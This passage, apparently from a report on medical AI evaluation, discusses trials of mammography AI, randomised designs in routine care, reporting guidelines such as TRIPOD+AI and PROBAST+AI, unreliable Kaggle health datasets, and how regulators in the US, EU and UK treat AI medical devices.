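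The product has also changed since MASAI, which used version 1.7 of Transpara. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. Both versions gave it to about 45% of interval cancers. A programme that adopted the new version with the old rules would therefore be using a somewhat different test from the one in the trial.

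PRAIM helps with some of these gaps. It covered machines from five manufacturers and seven times as many radiologists, and Vara updated its AI models three times during the study. When the researchers grouped women by age, breast density and whether they had been screened before, the estimated gain in detection was between 12% and 23% in every group. These results suggest that the benefit is not limited to a few Swedish clinics, but they do not guarantee that a product will work unchanged elsewhere. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's mammography AI at 12 British sites without letting it affect care, the new data differed enough to require different thresholds.

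Better reading of mammograms cannot eliminate interval cancers, because some are invisible on the image or grow after it is taken. Researchers on the Swedish trial ScreenTrustMRI therefore used AI to choose women with clear mammograms for an additional MRI scan. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that "early detection failure" was more than five times less common among high-risk women who had the scan. An earlier Dutch trial, DENSE, shows that such a figure can depend on whether it covers all women invited for a scan or only those who had one. Interval cancers were 50% less common among women invited to have an MRI scan than among those not invited, and over 80% less common among those who had one. Only the 50% figure compares the randomised groups. The larger reduction may partly reflect differences between women who accept an invitation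 and those who decline.

### Ways to randomise in routine care

MASAI was part of routine care. Women came to their usual appointments, only 172 opted out, and the researchers identified cancers through a regional cancer register and patient records. In a register-based randomised trial, researchers assign treatments by chance and use existing registers for some or all of the follow-up, which makes large trials much cheaper. Gaps in the register, such as missing information on smoking or severity, matter far less than in a study without randomisation, but the register must still record the outcome equally well in both groups. Researchers can reasonably assume this for cancer diagnoses, but the assumption is doubtful for sepsis, because an alert can prompt the tests that define a case.

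Sometimes researchers cannot sensibly randomise individuals. A doctor who has learned from sepsis alerts may treat patients without alerts differently, for instance. In a cluster randomised trial, they assign whole clinics, wards or working days instead. Patients in the same cluster tend to resemble each other, so the trial needs more of them, by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of patients per cluster and ρ measures how alike they are. Suppose ρ is 0.001. With 40 women per clinic day, a trial that randomises days needs only 4% more women than one that randomises individuals. With 22,000 women per screening centre, a trial that randomises centres needs 23 times as many.

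Staggered introduction, also called a stepped-wedge design, suits a health service that has already decided to give every clinic the tool. All clinics start without it and switch to it in random order. Readings with the tool therefore come later, on average, than readings without it. Suppose that three clinics switch in the second, third and fourth quarters of a year. The tool has no effect, but detection rises from 5.0 per 1,000 in the first quarter to 5.2, 5.4 and 5.6 because of better machines. Averaged over all clinics and quarters, detection is 5.5 with the tool and 5.1 without it. Researchers avoid mistaking this trend for an effect of the tool by comparing clinics within the same quarter. But once every clinic has switched, no comparison group remains for later screening rounds.

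EDITH, a British trial that has begun recruiting according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026), combines registers with cluster randomisation. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025) gives the plan, which covers 660,000 women at about 30 centres. Chance assigns each clinic day to one of three ways of reading:

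- two human readers, as now
- one human reader and AI in place of the second
- AI first, then one human reader for low-risk mammograms and two for high-risk ones

If a Tuesday clinic is assigned to AI as the second reader, all the women screened that day are in that group, including those with breast implants, whose images the AI cannot read. Two people read those images as usual. When a human reader and the AI disagree, another human reader or a panel decides. Because every centre uses all three methods, differences between centres should largely cancel out.

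Each group should contain about 220,000 women. If ordinary screening finds about 7.5 cancers per 1,000 women, as it did at five NHS services in the study of Google's AI, the researchers should be able to measure a difference in detection to within about 0.5 per 1,000. They consider one extra cancer detected per 1,000 worthwhile and will accept at most two extra recalls.

The trial also randomly assigns each centre one of several approved AI products. With only 30 centres, a direct comparison between products will be imprecise, so the team also plans to run them all on the same stored mammograms. This will show how well each product detects cancer, but not how it changes radiologists' decisions. The main analysis will come before the interval cancers are known, so the researchers will follow the women through screening records and cancer registers for at least three more years to identify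 them.

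## Reporting standards and regulators

Few medical models have been tested in a trial like MASAI, so journal editors, hospitals and regulators usually have to judge a model from a paper or a company's summary of its accuracy. Researchers have written guidelines to make these documents more complete and easier to assess. Regulators decide how much evidence a company needs before it can sell a model.

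### What the guidelines require

SPIRIT-AI (2020) covers protocols for trials of AI tools, and CONSORT-AI (2020) covers the final reports. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers the stage before a large trial, when staff first use a tool with patients on a small scale. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) provides a 27-item checklist for papers that build or test a prediction model. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides 34 questions for judging such models, 16 on building a model and 18 on testing it.

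| | TRIPOD+AI | PROBAST+AI | DECIDE-AI | SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Purpose, users and place in the care pathway | Assessor states the intended use first, then rates how well the study fits it | Intended patients, users and place in care | Purpose, users and place in care |
| Selection | Source of the data, reasons for using it and how representative it is | Is the dataset representative? | Entry criteria for patients and for their data | Entry criteria for patients and for their data |
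| Missing data | How researchers handled it and why they left anything out | Did researchers handle it appropriately? | How the tool copes with missing or poor inputs | How the tool copes with missing or poor inputs |
| Treatment | Treatments received and how researchers handled them, "if relevant" | No question | Whether users followed the tool's advice | How the tool's output contributed to decisions |

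Each guideline addresses a different threat. If a TRIPOD+AI report shows that the data came from volunteers, or that researchers dropped everyone without a urine test, readers can suspect selection bias. DECIDE-AI is meant to reveal problems that arise only when people use a tool, such as the German radiologists' habit of switching between viewers. A SPIRIT-AI protocol makes it harder for researchers to change the main outcome unnoticed once they have seen the results. CONSORT-AI requires researchers to name the version of the tool they tested, which matters when the company has since released another.

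As with TARGET, researchers can report every item in TRIPOD+AI and still do a poor study. Collins and colleagues state that TRIPOD+AI does not prescribe how to build or test a model and is not a tool for judging quality.

### A verdict on an invented model

Suppose developers use a national heart failure register of 30,000 patients to predict who will die within a year of diagnosis. They drop 9,000 patients who have no result for a blood test that measures strain on the heart. One of their predictors is the number of hospital stays in the year after diagnosis. They train the model on two-thirds of the remaining patients, test it on the other third and report an AUC of 0.85.

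An assessor using PROBAST+AI first writes down what the model is for, then answers questions in four domains. The table shows one question about testing the model from each domain.

| Domain | Question | Answer | Risk of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants and data sources | Is the dataset representative? | Yes, the register covers everyone diagnosed | Low |
| Predictors | Would every predictor be available when doctors use the model? | No, the hospital stays come later | High |
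| Outcome | Did researchers determine the outcome in the same way for everyone? | Yes, from the death register | Low |
| Analysis | Did researchers handle missing data appropriately? | No, they dropped 9,000 patients | High |

The overall verdict is a high risk of bias, so the AUC of 0.85 may be far from the true value. The assessor rates the quality of the model's development separately, and the same two faults would count against it there too.

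An assessor can answer "no" to a question and still rate the domain as low risk. If the developers had dropped only 90 patients, the assessor could reasonably have rated the analysis as low risk. Moons and colleagues allow an overall rating of low risk for a model without external validation, provided that the dataset was large, the developers tested the model properly within it and the other three domains are sound. Some reviewers are stricter, so two reviews can rate the same model differently. *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis*, for example, rated a domain as high risk if it had a single "no" or "probably no".

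The developers now correct their mistakes by removing the hospital stays, handling the missing blood tests properly, checking calibration and testing the model on another country's register. The AUC falls to 0.76, but the assessor can answer "yes" to every question that applies, so the verdict changes to a low risk of bias.

Suppose the model also includes whether a patient takes a certain drug, and the developers recommend it to doctors who are deciding whether to prescribe that drug. The drug lowers the risk of death, but for one woman the model predicts a 14% risk with the drug and 11% without it, because doctors in both countries gave the drug to sicker patients. An assessor using PROBAST+AI would still rate the risk of bias as "low", because the tool defines bias as a systematic error in the estimate of a model's predictive performance. The estimated AUC of 0.76 has no such error, and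 the model predicts well as long as doctors keep prescribing as before.

None of the 34 questions mentions treatment. The framework for stating a model's purpose includes a "comparator", but this is another model rather than another treatment. A careful assessor could still object under applicability, a separate rating of whether the participants, predictors and outcome suit the intended use. But the assessor would have to think of confounding without a prompt.

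TRIPOD+AI does better here, because it requires authors to give details of treatments and how they handled them, "if relevant". Developers judge the relevance themselves, though, and those who have not thought about treatment may well decide that it is not relevant. Van Geloven and colleagues want to extend the guidelines so that developers must state the treatment conditions under which their predictions hold.

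The problem was well known before either guideline appeared. Wilkinson, Arnold and colleagues (2020) argued in *Time to reality check the promises of machine learning-powered precision medicine* that no algorithm can identify the best treatment from observational data alone.

### How often researchers meet the standards

A search of nine leading medical informatics journals from 2010 to 2023 found external validation in only 3.7% of machine-learning papers, or 239 of roughly 6,500 (Marconi and Cabitza, 2025, *Show and tell*). Of those 239 papers, 232 appeared in the last five years of the period.

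The true share is probably higher. Marconi and Cabitza searched only titles, abstracts and keywords for terms such as "external validation", so they would have missed papers that mentioned a second hospital only in the main text. Their total also includes reviews and other papers with no model to validate. Reviewers who read the papers themselves have found larger shares, though still minorities. Wilkinson and colleagues cite a review of deep learning for medical images in which 20 of 82 studies (24%) tested their models on patients from elsewhere. In *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores, Machine Learning*, which concerns appendicitis in children, three of ten studies did so.

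One successful external test does not show that a model will be accurate in other places or at later times. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) point out in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that a model's accuracy will vary because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time.

The appendicitis review cites a study of 152 machine-learning models in which 87% of the analyses were at high risk of bias, and another in which 79% of studies did not address calibration. *Prognostic Models for Incident Hypertension* summarises six earlier reviews of models that predict high blood pressure. In one review, only four of 53 studies had a low risk of bias, and in another, 19 of 52 did. None of the six found any study of whether using such a model improved care.

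Some studies get poor ratings because they are poorly reported. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* used the original 2019 version of PROBAST because many of the papers it reviewed lacked the details that PROBAST+AI requires. The review team expected the newer tool to measure mainly missing information rather than demonstrated bias. A scoring system in *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) should make it easier to compare the completeness of model reporting across fields.

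The guidelines are voluntary unless a journal or funder enforces them. In *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues call on leading journals to reject models that have not been externally validated on a sufficiently large independent dataset, and to require reports of calibration and uncertainty. These requirements would remove many weak models, but they would not have stopped the corrected heart failure model, which passed those tests, because they do not cover how past treatment affected the data.

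### Datasets of unknown origin

A model can also fail because nobody knows where its data came from. Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student in Australia, was looking for research data when he found many health datasets on Kaggle, a website for data analysis practice and competitions. He could not find out who had collected them, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes*.

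Gibson, White and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, examined two of these datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes, using nine TRIPOD+AI items. Neither dataset came with information on when, where, why or how the data were collected, and they could not establish that the patients were real. Still, 125 published studies had built prediction models from the two datasets, and 86 review articles had cited those models. There was evidence that three models had been used in clinical practice, and a medical device patent cited one.

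Another 11 models had become computer or phone tools, and two stroke calculators were still online when The Medical Republic published *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*. Journals have retracted seven of the articles, according to QUT (2026), the Brisbane university where several of the researchers work.

Most of the problems in earlier sections concern real patients whose records omit something important. Here researchers cannot tell what is missing, because they do not know which hospital, country or decade the records describe. Testing a model on held-back rows of the same file would not reveal the problem, since a model could predict outcomes for invented patients very accurately. Peer reviewers could have caught it by checking one TRIPOD+AI item, which requires authors to describe the source of their data and explain why they used it. An author who writes only "Kaggle"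 has not met this requirement, because Kaggle is just the website that hosts the file. Gibson and colleagues want journals and data repositories to require this information.

### Trials of authorised devices

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) checked every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by 5 December 2025 to find out how many had been through a clinical trial.

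| | Devices | Share of all devices |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Results in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluated on patient-centred outcomes | 3 | 0.2% |

A patient-centred outcome is one that patients would notice, such as death, a stroke or a better quality of life. Of the 34 trials, 28 used diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure as their main outcome, 32 had company sponsors, and 25 enrolled no more than 500 people. Radiology had 1,059 devices but only three linked trials.

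These figures probably understate the evidence. The researchers found trials through links in the FDA's public summaries, and they could not open some of those links. They would also have missed trials that began after the FDA published its summary, as trials of products already on sale often do. However, "prospective" means only that researchers planned the study before collecting the data. They may not have assigned the tool at random. Abulibdeh and colleagues describe 62% of the studies as observational, and in their own table they class four of the 34 as retrospective.

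The 0.2% also needs context because many radiology products do modest jobs, such as sharpening an image or measuring an organ, for which a trial with deaths as the main outcome would make little sense. The researchers did not compare AI with other medical devices, many of which also reach the market without trials.

*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a review of 903 AI devices authorised by August 2024, in which 24% had no clinical performance study and only 2% of the investigations were randomised. It adds that devices without clinical validation were 2.8 times as likely to be recalled. This comparison may be confounded, since a company that skips clinical studies may also take less care over the rest of its product.

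The number of devices keeps growing, and Youn counted 1,430 on the FDA's list of authorised devices with decisions up to the end of 2025. The list leaves out software that never went through the FDA. Hospitals had been using Epic's sepsis model for about six years when the agency authorised its first AI tool for sepsis in 2024.

### Rules in the United States

Most AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. If the older product entered the same way, a chain of devices can be on sale without anyone having tested whether the first one helped patients. Companies with a new kind of low- or moderate-risk device use the De Novo route, which requires evidence of the device's own safety and effectiveness. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, for which companies must supply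 clinical evidence. According to Abulibdeh and colleagues, FDA guidance recommends prospective trials but does not require them, even for high-risk technologies.

The FDA also accepts non-randomised evidence. Under guidance first issued in 2017, companies can use registers and health records to support an application if the data are relevant and reliable enough for the question. Good records may be enough to support a claim about accuracy, but a company claiming that patients live longer would face the same confounding as the heart failure researchers.

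Software changes more often than most devices, so the FDA lets companies submit a predetermined change control plan that describes what they will change and how they will test the new version. If the FDA agrees, the company can make those changes without a new application.

After a device goes on sale, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to it. This system suits failures such as a broken pump, but it would probably have missed the harm at the hypothetical cancer centre, because no individual death there would have looked like a software fault. Monitoring the model's accuracy could also have been misleading, because its AUC rose.

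### Rules in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, requires a clinical evaluation of every device. Manufacturers can base it on their own studies or, under certain conditions, on published studies of an equivalent device. Implants and devices in the highest risk class normally need a clinical investigation, but it does not have to be randomised. An independent body generally has to check software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment before it can go on sale.

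Manufacturers must also keep collecting clinical data after the sale, and the regulation mentions registers as one way to do so. A register can show how often patients have a bad outcome after doctors use a tool. Researchers still need a fair comparison group to find out whether the tool caused or prevented bad outcomes.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds requirements for AI devices that need such an independent check. Their training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and manufacturers must plan for human oversight and monitoring. These rules will not apply to medical devices before August 2027. They address selection and poor data more directly than confounding, because a dataset can represent a country's patients perfectly and still reflect doctors' reasons for treating them. Marconi and Cabitza add that validation in the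 act mainly means confirming that a system performs as expected before deployment, but they want tests on data from other institutions.

The European Health Data Space, a separate law in force since 2025, will give researchers and companies a common way to apply for access to health records across the EU. Most of its rules on this access apply from March 2029. Data holders will have to describe the source and main characteristics of each dataset, which should prevent a repeat of the Kaggle problem for data obtained this way. Larger and more varied datasets will also make external validation easier, but they will still lack symptoms that doctors never recorded. People can generally opt out of having their data used for research, and if those who opt out differ in health from those who don't, the data will have a milder form of the selection seen in UK Biobank.

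### Rules in the United Kingdom

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates AI tools as medical devices. The law does not require a randomised trial for each one. Since June 2025, manufacturers selling in Great Britain have had stricter duties to collect and review data on their devices in use and to report serious incidents. Northern Ireland largely follows EU device rules.

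The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on what to use, has given more detailed advice on non-randomised evidence. For studies that estimate treatment effects from routine data, its 2022 framework recommends designing the study to emulate a target trial and testing how much hidden bias could change the result. Of the rules and guidance described here, the framework deals most directly with confounding. However, it is advice on evidence for NICE's decisions, and a company can sell a device without following it.

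*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* argues that the evidence for medical software should be proportionate to its risks, but finds that regulators give little guidance on suitable methods. A developer can therefore know that a tool needs clinical evidence but not whether a comparison of past records would be enough.

### Should regulators demand trials?

Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that companies will not run enough trials voluntarily. Investors reward a company for getting its product authorised, and insurers may pay for the product whether or not it improves health. A trial costs money and might show that the product does not work. New drugs need evidence from trials before they go on sale, and a model used to decide who gets a drug can do as much harm as the drug itself.

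One proposal sets out three stages of testing. Before authorisation, a company would test its model on past data from varied groups of patients. Around the time of authorisation, it would run a prospective study of at least 500 people in ordinary care. Afterwards, it would have to run a multicentre trial of at least 2,000 people, measuring outcomes that matter to patients.

Even the trial at the last stage may be too small. By a rough calculation, a randomised trial of 2,000 people has an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 10% to 6.5%, but few prediction models are likely to reduce deaths that much. Detecting a fall from 10% to 9% would require about 27,000 people, and separate results for older patients or ethnic minorities would require many more. The MASAI trial included more than 100,000 women, which was still too few to confirm a 12% reduction in interval cancers.

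Cost is a serious objection to requiring trials. Hospitals use different record systems, staff need training and researchers have to agree on how to define outcomes. A small company might abandon a useful tool rather than pay for a trial. Delay can also harm patients. If a tool would prevent one death per 1,000 patients and hospitals would use it for 100,000 patients a year, holding it back for a three-year trial would lead to about 300 avoidable deaths. But if the tool would cause one death per 1,000 patients, the same delay would prevent about 300 deaths. Nobody can be sure before a trial whether a tool will prevent deaths or cause them, and the cases in earlier sections give little reason to assume it will prevent them.

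Regulators can reduce cost and delay by letting hospitals introduce a tool while assigning it at random, as in EDITH or a staggered introduction.

Frequent updates are harder to deal with, because a company may have replaced the tested version by the time the trial results appear. How much this matters depends on what the tool does. If it finds cancers on mammograms, researchers can run the old and new versions on the same stored images and see which detects more. The tumour is there whichever version they use, so the earlier trial remains a useful guide, although radiologists may respond differently to the new version. If a tool recommends vasopressin, the stored records do not show what would have happened to patients under the new advice, so a substantial change would justify another trial.

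Whether a trial is required could reasonably depend on whether the model influences treatment. Accuracy tests may be enough for software that measures the volume of a heart, because a doctor can check the measurement against the image, but they are not enough for a model that influences who receives a liver, a drug or an intensive-care bed. The case for a randomised trial is strongest for these models, and the trial should be large enough to detect a realistic benefit or harm.
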